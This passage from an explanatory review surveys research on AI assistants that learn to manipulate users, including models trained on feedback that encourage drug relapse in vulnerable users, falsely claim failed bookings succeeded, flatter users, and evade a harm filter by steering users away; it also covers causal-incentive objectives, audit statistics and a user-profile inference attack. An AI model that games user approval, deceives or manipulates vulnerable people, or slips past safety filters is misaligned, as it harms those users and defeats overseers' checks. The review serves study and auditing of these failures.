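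### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated three steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, and another language model rates its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
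2. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had earned a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had earned a thumbs-down.
3. Training makes the approved answers more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

They used four settings, and at first every simulated user rewarded bad answers:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
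|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A problem such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or table, when the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from it |
| Action advice | Doubt about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

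Before training, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, with exceptions in some action-advice conversations. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", because it is unrealistic to assume that all of them would reward encouragement to gamble. Gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and gave high ratings when it encouraged them, while the rest were independent and did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

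In one comparison, a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine asked a chatbot whether a small dose would help him get through the week. The model told him to take it when the notes about him described someone who depended on the chatbot's guidance, but it answered the same message with a warning against relapse when the notes described someone willing to examine his addiction.

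As in the invented sales figures, treating the two groups differently earned the highest reward.

### Recognizing vulnerable users without being told

In the main experiment, the model received notes on each user's character. To test whether a firewall that withheld these notes would be enough, Williams and colleagues changed what the model could learn about the users. In this version, half of the users were gameable.

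In one version, the notes gave each user's favourite colour instead of mentioning gullibility. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful. A filter that removed every psychological term from the notes would have left the favourite colours in.

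Other versions had no notes. If the opening message made a user's type fairly clear, the model again learned quickly. When the opening messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled with one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two-turn ones. In the final version, both groups had identical opening messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was gameable. The trained model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

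The last result might not hold for a rare group. Suppose a harmful answer gains *g* in reward from a gameable user and loses *c* with anyone else, and let *p* be the probability, given the conversation so far, that the user is gameable. The harmful answer pays on average when

*p* · *g* > (1 − *p*) · *c*.

If *g* and *c* are equal, *p* has to exceed 50%. When half of all users are gameable, even a slight hint that a user is gameable is enough to pass that threshold. When only 2% are gameable, the hint has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. Withholding notes could therefore protect a small group better than a large one, although Williams and colleagues did not test a rare group without notes.

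### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

The researchers tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to stop harmful answers in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so those scores overstated how much safer the model had become. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on those tests as the original model, so an audit needs to sample rare users deliberately.

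The other safeguard was to filter out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful before training on the rest. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its instructions described hiding an error as deception.

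In therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained.

Reading the model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though its reasoning about the restaurant owner also mentioned keeping him coming back.

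These experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in practice. The booking tool failed every time, and in the action-advice setting, users who tried the harmful action always had a good experience. The simulated ratings may not resemble real people's ratings, but the main result only requires that a few real users reward answers that harm them.

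### Persuasion training and deployed models

Later studies trained models to persuade or win over an audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models from the Qwen and Llama families for sales, elections and social media. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten cases. Training Qwen for sales with one method raised its rate of misrepresentation by 57% in relative terms, and training it for social media with another method raised its rate of disinformation by 189%.

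*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise found that misaligned behaviour rose substantially when the reward depended only on how far the listener's belief moved. Such a reward favours whatever strategy shifts beliefs most, honest or not. The paper's remedies worked better than those of Williams and colleagues. Explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also scored how the model persuaded made it both better behaved and more persuasive. A company might welcome both improvements, but a more persuasive model could still choose which honest arguments to use based on each listener's weaknesses.

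Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on that prediction and compared them live, with at least a million prompts each:

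| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the most strongly trained version learned to say goodbye too soon, sometimes on every turn. Its tone also became more cheerful. The 28% increase in hearts was from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 answers. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may reveal a lot about themselves.

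Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated lonely or dependent users differently. It could have learned to, since the reward model's input included up to ten turns of the conversation along with the answer, and other reward models' scores are known to vary with who the user is.

OpenAI had a more visible failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launch. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused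 too much on short-term feedback".

Users in a small trial had liked the update, and most of OpenAI's own tests looked good. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people.

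### Drawing an incentive as a path

A training reward can encourage a system to act on the traits people already have or to change those traits. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two with *causal influence diagrams*. These have nodes for the system's decision, its reward and other relevant variables. An arrow means one node directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means the system observes that variable before it acts.

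For the insurance assistant, the diagram contains these paths:

- earlier anxiety → answer
- answer → sale
- answer → later anxiety → sale

The last path gives the assistant a possible reason to make people anxious, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. Let *U* be the total reward, *X* the variable in question and *X*(*d*) the value it would take if the system made decision *d*. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some *d* gives

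E[*U* with *X* set to *X*(*d*)] ≠ E[*U*],

given what the system has observed. In this case, one imagines that the assistant sends its usual answer but that the customer ends up as anxious as a different answer would have made them. If expected sales change, the assistant can use anxiety as a means of selling.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive, meaning that some choice of numbers creates it, exactly when the diagram contains a directed path from the decision through *X* to the reward. Without that path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. When the path is present, the diagram alone doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

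Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts influence opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and therefore more predictable. They would instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would still have a reason to recommend posts the user likes, but would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

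The predictor must not be trained on data that reflects the changes it is supposed to ignore. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), warns that an incentive to control one variable might produce the same decisions as an incentive to control another. If the predictor was trained on data from people whom earlier posts had already polarized, maximizing predicted clicks could favour the same polarizing posts.

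A simpler idea is to make the system short-sighted, so that it can't gain later from changing someone now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this helps only sometimes. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a believer, and every later exposure scores 100. The plan produces a net gain only if the system looks at least three steps ahead. Clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it. Williams and colleagues produced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations by optimizing the user's response to a single answer.

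### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the idea of ignoring a path. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is subtle (it is hard to specify which values would be good) and manipulable (deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm). Political beliefs are one of its examples. Anxiety plausibly qualifies too, since it is hard to specify how worried each customer should be.

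A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. If *Z*(*ā*) is how the delicate part would have developed after some default action *ā*, the system chooses the action *a* that maximizes

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))].

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate part of the state.

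| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1 | Reward 1 |
| Take the short path | Blocked | Reward 10 |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | No effect |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person would keep blocking the short path even if pushed, so it takes the long path and earns 1.

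If the person falls in for another reason, the agent takes the short path, because its plan now accounts for the person being in the river. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making a tenth of the agent's actions random, so that it sometimes barged by accident. They also scored every agent with an 11-point penalty for barging that was not part of the agents' own objectives. The ordinary agent scored −1, while the path-specific agent scored 1 without random actions and averaged 0.9 with them.

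They then simulated a system that recommends ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click become more loyal to the service, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. The simulation regularly copied the best-scoring recommenders over the worst, and the new objective changed how it calculated those scores. The researchers tried three default assumptions about preferences:

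- They would stay fixed.
- They would develop as they would under random recommendations.
- Each user would come to like their favourite topic slightly more.

All three slowed the drift in preferences over 100 runs but didn't stop it, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty grew about as much as before. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it changes their preferences even without an incentive to.

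### Penalizing changes in preference

A penalty takes account of such accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give a recommender more reward if the items it leads someone to choose would also appeal to that person under other preferences. Let *r*(*u*) be the value of the chosen item to someone with preferences *u*. At each step, the recommender maximizes

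*r*(current preferences) + ν₁ *r*(initial preferences) + ν₂ *r*(natural preferences).

"Natural" preferences are those the person would have developed with a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1 in the experiments. Each column below shows how well the recommended items suited one set of preferences:

| Recommender | Current | Initial | Natural | Total |
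|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender moved users' preferences towards one region, where their choices were more predictable. The penalty kept users closer to both their initial and natural preferences, but reduced engagement (the "Current" column) by about 30%. The penalized system was bound to have the better total, since it was trained to maximize it. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

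More usefully, the method did not need direct access to users' preferences. The researchers trained a model of how preferences change on records of what the simulated users saw and chose. They then trained a recommender against that model and tested it on the simulated users themselves. The recommender scored 15.52 in total with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The method assumed that people choose items in a known way given their preferences, but the model's predictions stayed fairly accurate when the researchers made this assumption somewhat wrong.

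The penalty still leaves a path from the recommendation through preferences to the reward, so the recommender may have an incentive to control preferences. It could even gain by keeping them from changing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system should not try to keep preferences static, and hope that combining several measures will limit the problem. A path-specific objective avoids the incentive to control preferences but does not penalize accidental changes. For the insurance assistant, a penalty would therefore count against an honest answer that happened to frighten people, while a path-specific objective would not.

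### Why the incentive and the firewall are different problems

An assistant with no incentive to make users anxious may still have an incentive to detect which users are anxious. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. A response incentive exists for a variable if every optimal policy changes its decision in some circumstances when that variable changes. They prove that for a sensitive attribute, such as race, this happens exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, in the original sense of the term. In their example, race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school helps predict grades. The remedy is a firewall that withholds the school from the predictor. This changes what the system can observe, whereas a path-specific objective changes what it can gain.

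In the invented sales figures, an alarming answer raises sales to anxious customers from 15% to 30%. Suppose 11 of the extra 15 points come from the answer making people more anxious, and the other 4 from it matching a fear they already had. A path-specific objective ignores the 11 points, so the alarming answer scores 19% with anxious customers. Suppose it still scores 10% with calm customers.

| Policy | Ordinary sales score | Path-specific score |
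|---|---|---|
| Plain answer to everyone | 15% | 15% |
| Alarming answer to everyone | 20% | 14.5% |
| Alarming answer to anxious customers only | 22.5% | 17% |

With the new objective alone, the assistant still does best by targeting anxious customers. With a firewall alone, it alarms everyone. With both, it does best by giving everyone the plain answer, but if the existing fear accounted for more than 5 points, alarming everyone would still score higher.

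The same distinction applies to the simulated therapy patients. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" because their models mostly exploited how users already gave feedback rather than changing users' preferences, although they note that one could describe the mathematics either way. An objective that removed any benefit from making patients more dependent would still reward the model for encouraging patients who were already dependent.

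### What the designer has to know

To use a path-specific objective, the designer must decide in advance which traits are delicate, draw the causal links correctly and observe the traits at least partly. If the designer lists anxiety but not loneliness, training can still reward the assistant for making people lonely. Observing anxiety means estimating it, so the company would need a trait detector, as it would for erasure, though perhaps only during training.

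The objective also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which experiments can't measure beyond a single step. Suppose an alarming answer on Monday leads a customer to read the insurer's page on hospital costs. The page explains the cover, which should count toward the objective, but it also makes the customer more anxious, which should not. To separate these effects on Tuesday's sale, the designer needs to know how the same customer would have behaved after learning what the page says without becoming more anxious from it. No experiment can have the same customer both read the page and not read it. A simulation can rerun the same person with the same random events, but then the result depends on the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest approximations, such as freezing the trait at its current value, that remove the incentive even when they estimate the effect badly.

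Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if its side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. But if the content that most interests a user is also the most likely to radicalize them, a recommender designed only to interest people would radicalize them by accident. Stability is very hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

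Freezing someone's preferences can also do harm. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a system that takes its objective from Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies and to draw him back in if he changes his mind. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet, and so changes his preferences without aiming to. This counts as an incentive to influence him under the paper's broader definition, which applies when every optimal policy changes how preferences develop compared with doing nothing.

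An insurance assistant that treated a customer's current anxiety as fixed would likewise gain nothing by calming them, even if they overestimated the risk.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones that use initial or natural preferences, and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective requires that every version of the person, before and after any influence, would be at least as satisfied with the system's behaviour as with inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

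## Testing whether a separation holds

Whatever method a company uses to keep traits from shaping answers, an auditor can test the finished assistant in the same basic way. For the insurance example, the steps are:

1. Set up two copies of the assistant that differ only in one stored note, "worries about health".
2. Ask both, in identical words, whether the extra medical cover is worth £40.
3. Repeat with fresh copies to collect many answers from each.
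4. Compare how often the answers mention a hospital bill.

The auditor repeats the test because answers vary by chance. Suppose the bill appears in 7 of 10 answers with the note and 1 of 10 without it. If the note had no effect, the labels "with" and "without" would be arbitrary. Only about 2% of the ways to shuffle those labels among the 20 answers give a gap at least that large in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

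Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply this permutation test to the meaning of whole answers. They score how similar pairs of answers are within one group and between the two groups, then check whether the scores differ more than shuffling would explain. A negative result shows only that the similarity score detected no difference, and a slightly more worrying tone might barely change that score.

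Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, prove that a system breaks noninterference exactly when changing the protected input, with all other inputs fixed, can causally affect the visible output. Such experiments test for this effect. The paper also proves that no outside test can establish with certainty whether a system satisfies noninterference. An assistant that ignored the note could produce the same 20 answers by luck. More repetition makes that very unlikely, but an assistant that passed every test could still treat the next user differently in a situation that nobody tested.

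An assistant can learn a trait from a stored profile or from earlier chats, so an auditor should vary the two separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses the same 3,298 test items in 13 conditions. Some conditions include a user profile, some include a long earlier conversation, and some include both. The profile and the conversation can each match the user or not. An auditor could use a similar design to test whether deleting the note "worries about health" from a profile is enough to keep that trait from influencing persuasive output.

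### OpenAI's test with users' names

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, ran a test of this kind on six OpenAI models. They used 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT Plus users and changed only the user's name, choosing names associated with a gender and with one of four racial groups. They kept only the first message of each chat, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

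GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers. For gender, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Chance alone can produce such pairs. If a model suggests engineering projects half the time and education projects half the time, whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs will fit the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it. The researchers therefore used a net score,

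P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it),

which is zero in this example. They also hid which answer went to which group, because GPT-4o had called nearly any difference harmful when it knew.

For every model except the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random prompts and below 1% on each of 66 common tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories. The researchers found no significant differences in measures of answer quality such as accuracy. In four models, the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, reduced the frequency of the stereotypes by a factor of 3 to 12. But Demir and colleagues found that reinforcement learning widened differences in their small model, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

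In GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions. An auditor who types "I worry about my health" into the custom instructions might therefore underestimate the effect of the same note in memory.

GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with people's on gender stereotypes (a correlation of 0.86), but much less on stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34) and on which answer used simpler language (0.48). An audit of persuasion would need judgments of tone and framing, which may be as hard to automate as those last two.

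Eloundou and colleagues' method is limited for psychological traits mainly because every user's message had the same wording. They point out that it can't detect bias that comes from differences in writing style or topic, which are how an assistant would usually recognize an anxious user.

### What a certificate covers

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, turn paired tests into a statistical guarantee. They put the same random prefix before each prompt in a set that differs only in a demographic group, such as one prompt about a man and one about a woman. An automatic detector then marks the set of answers as biased or unbiased. After testing 50 random prefixes, they calculate a range for the probability that a set is unbiased, with at least 95% confidence.

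The guarantee covers one model, one set of prompts, one distribution of prefixes and one detector. Changing the prefixes can change the result substantially. On prompts about professions, Mistral-7B's responses were always unbiased without a prefix. With prefixes made from altered jailbreaks, the probability of an unbiased response had average certified bounds of 22% and 42%. The detector for these prompts agreed with human judgments of bias in 76% of cases, and a model could pass by refusing to answer.

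Fifty samples also leave a good deal of room for bias. If all 50 sets are unbiased, the lower limit *p* satisfies

*p*⁵⁰ = 0.025,

so *p* is about 93%. Raising it to 99% would take about 370 unbiased sets in a row. If an auditor drew users at random and certified the insurance assistant at 93%, the assistant could still manipulate every member of a group that made up 2% of its users.

### Why a clean swap is difficult

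Changing a trait in a prompt also changes the words, and models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates is not statistically significant, although the gender result alone would look like bias.

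They therefore recommend comparing every swap with a harmless edit of about the same size. When they reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold. The same method still found clear gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the comparison doesn't hide real effects.

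For the insurance assistant, the harmless edit could be a note about football in place of the note about health. The auditor should also check the direction of any change. A harmless edit may make the hospital bill more likely in some conversations and less likely in others, but an assistant that exploits anxiety would be expected to shift mostly in one direction. Where the model's probabilities are available, they show more than counts of changed answers, because a drop from 95% to 85% in the probability of recommending the cover leaves the most likely answer the same. Demir and colleagues' results are a reason to test open-ended answers as well as forced choices.

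A stated trait can also change what a model assumes about the rest of the person. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play users who either liked or avoided risk, then make choices unrelated to risk, such as between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. When the prompt gave the user a definite colour preference, changing the user's appetite for risk shifted the choice by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios. When the prompt said the user had no preference, it did so in 38% to 76% of them, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*.

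The gap can distort an experiment's main result. In simulated investment decisions, the researchers measured how much more often risk-seeking users chose a volatile fund than cautious users did. The difference was 95 percentage points when the volatile fund's brochure was vividly coloured and 69.5 points when it was muted, although the prompts said that the users had no colour preference and that the colours were random.

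An auditor who writes that a customer is anxious, and adds that nothing else about them is unusual, may therefore still change what the assistant assumes about the customer's health or income. Giving definite values, such as "no medical conditions" and "earns £35,000", should work better, but in Ren and colleagues' tests, a definite preference for muted colours sometimes weakened the effect of risk appetite itself. Their models were playing users rather than advising them, so the size of the problem may differ for an assistant.

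The result applies more directly to audits in which language models play the users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives each test account a persona with a gender, age, location, race, education and political type. If an auditor changes only the politics, the simulated person may also start to browse differently in ways unrelated to politics. This is acceptable for finding out what different kinds of user see, but it makes differences in what they see hard to attribute to politics.

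Asking the model whether a trait affected its answer cannot replace the swap. In 515 of 800 tests by Ren and colleagues, models correctly reported at least 90% of the time that the user had no preference, yet their choices still shifted by more than 15 points.

### Inferring the user model from behaviour

A swap works only if the auditor knows which trait to change. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, developed a method, UMPeek, that could help find out. They present it as a privacy attack by an outsider who can send an assistant ordinary requests but can't read its memory. It works roughly like this:

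1. Make a request that leaves a choice open, such as asking for a restaurant without mentioning diet.
2. If the assistant recommends vegetarian places, form the hypothesis that its user model contains a vegetarian diet.
3. Repeat the request to see whether the choice recurs.
4. Make a different request that tests the same hypothesis, such as asking for catering.
5. Keep the hypothesis only if later choices support it and none contradicts it.

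With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek recovered information from the user model with an F1 score of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven other attacks. Most of the improvement came from the choice of follow-ups. On a smaller, balanced set of tests, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed sequence of about as many requests scored 0.281.

Li and colleagues also tested memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using 20 invented user histories for each and at most three requests per user. UMPeek's average score was 0.500, and the next best was 0.180. The researchers used only information they had confirmed the service had stored, so the scores don't show how much these services store.

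An outside auditor could run the method on test accounts with invented histories, or on volunteers' accounts. If the results suggested that the insurance assistant treats a customer as worried about illness, the auditor could use a swap to confirm it. This check is necessary because more than a third of UMPeek's claims in the balanced tests were wrong. If the method doesn't recover a trait, that is weak evidence that the assistant doesn't use it, since the trait may affect only choices that the requests never prompted. Li and colleagues' examples are also mostly preferences, such as an interest in travel photography, and the method might work less well for vulnerabilities.

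### How many users and answers an audit needs

An audit can easily miss a small group. Williams and colleagues' model learned to harm only the 2% of users who rewarded it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen users include at least one person from such a group is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which first reaches 95% at *n* = 149. Even then, the auditor may have only one such user, and a few answers to one person would be hard to tell from chance.

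Small differences between groups need large samples too. Suppose the assistant recommends the cover in 10% of its answers without the note and 12% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of answers needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.12. This gives about 3,800.

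The two problems combine when a large effect is limited to a few users. If the stored notes raise the recommendation rate by 50 percentage points for 2% of users and do nothing for the rest, the average rises by only one point.

| What the auditor wants | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of including someone from a 2% group | 149 random users |
| To detect a rise from 10% to 12% | About 3,800 answers per group |
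| To detect a 50-point rise among 2% of users from the average for all users (10% to 11%) | About 14,750 answers per group |
| To detect the same rise by testing only the affected users (10% to 60%) | Fewer than 20 answers per group |

An auditor who can guess which users are vulnerable therefore needs far fewer answers than one who samples at random. The figures in the last three rows assume independent answers. Thousands of answers to a single prompt would measure the effect on that prompt precisely but reveal little about the effect on other prompts.

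### Outputs, activations and data flows

With access to a model's activations, an auditor can test how a trait affects an answer. Ren and colleagues blocked their models' access to the description of risk appetite during the comparison of options. This reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%, which shows that most of the influence depended on that access. But it also removed nearly all of the effect that risk appetite should have had on risky choices. Like a test of outputs, this kind of intervention shows the trait's effect only in the cases tested.

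By inspecting data flows, an auditor can prove that stored notes don't affect the writer's output (noninterference), even for requests nobody tested, as in the design where nothing passes from the profiler to the writer. But if the notes can reach the writer, inspection doesn't show whether the model uses them, so the auditor still needs to test outputs.

The three kinds of evidence therefore suit different definitions of separation:

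| Property | Outputs | Activations | Data flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference from stored notes | Can refute it with high confidence but not prove it | Can show how a note affects an answer | Can prove it if no route exists |
| Statistical independence | Can refute it or limit the likely gap, if users' traits are known | Can suggest causes of a gap | Can't prove it, because requests reveal traits |
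| Independence given the request | Can refute it or limit the likely gap, if users' traits are known | Can suggest causes of a gap | Can prove it only if every detail of wording counts as part of the request |
| Counterfactual invariance, request held fixed | Can refute it, or support it for the kinds of prompt tested | Can show which internal route causes a difference | Can't prove it if the wording reveals the trait |
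| Counterfactual invariance, request free to change | Can't settle it without a causal model of how the trait changes requests | Can't settle it, for the same reason | Can't settle it, for the same reason |

Outside tests are also harder to interpret when several companies contribute to what the user sees. If two test accounts with different histories get different ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI's system may have used the histories, or an advertiser may have responded to information it received. Tschantz and colleagues describe this problem for Google's ads and conclude that such an experiment tests Google and its advertisers as a single system. An auditor would need to inspect the systems from inside to find out whether OpenAI or an advertiser used the information, or to verify OpenAI's claim that ads never reach the model that writes the answers.

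## What separation would prevent and what it would cost

Even a firewall that passed every audit would do little good if knowing people's traits hardly helped an assistant persuade them. Most experiments on this question compare an AI that has some facts about each participant with one that has none. The facts usually come from questionnaires, so the results show how much roughly correct knowledge helps a persuader.

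### Whether knowing the person helps

The early evidence conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's psychological profiles in four studies with 1,788 participants. In the last study, it used the Big Five scores of 297 people to write each of them ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, and the researchers compared these with ads from generic prompts. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in this work found the personalized messages more persuasive, and that these messages had more influence on outcomes such as what people would pay.

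Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage. Political messages that GPT-4 wrote to fit each reader's demographic attributes changed people's opinions, but generic messages did so just as well, even when GPT-4 knew more attributes. The most convincing argument may be the same for most people, or GPT-4 may have had a poor idea of what narrow demographic groups believe. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) adds that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that the result is more likely a lower bound on the advantage of targeting than an upper limit.

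The best-known figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people held short debates on social and political questions with either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent without it.

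That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knows. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the human, though that increase was not statistically significant. Adding the information raised them by a further 48.7% (1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.812). The original article called this further increase significant, but an *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, changing the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the odds. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the 81.2% figure as evidence that personalization is "a decisive factor".

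A much larger study gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They personalized the conversations in three ways:

- They told the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it.
- They trained the model on conversations labelled with that information and nine demographic and political facts.
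- They used a reward model with the same information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalization shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Other changes had larger effects. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructing it just to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how much they shifted opinions.

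Personalization can also backfire when the information is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic appeals. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. A seller whose assistant often misjudges customers therefore has a commercial reason to stop it from using its weaker guesses.

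Some other experiments can't isolate the value of personal information. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred users' demographics, interests and personality and worked ads for suitable products into its answers. Among their 179 participants, those who got GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads rated the answers more credible and helpful than did those who got its answers without ads. But no group saw untargeted ads, so the profiles may have contributed nothing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but that comparison doesn't show whether personal information helps either of them.

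### Why the results differ

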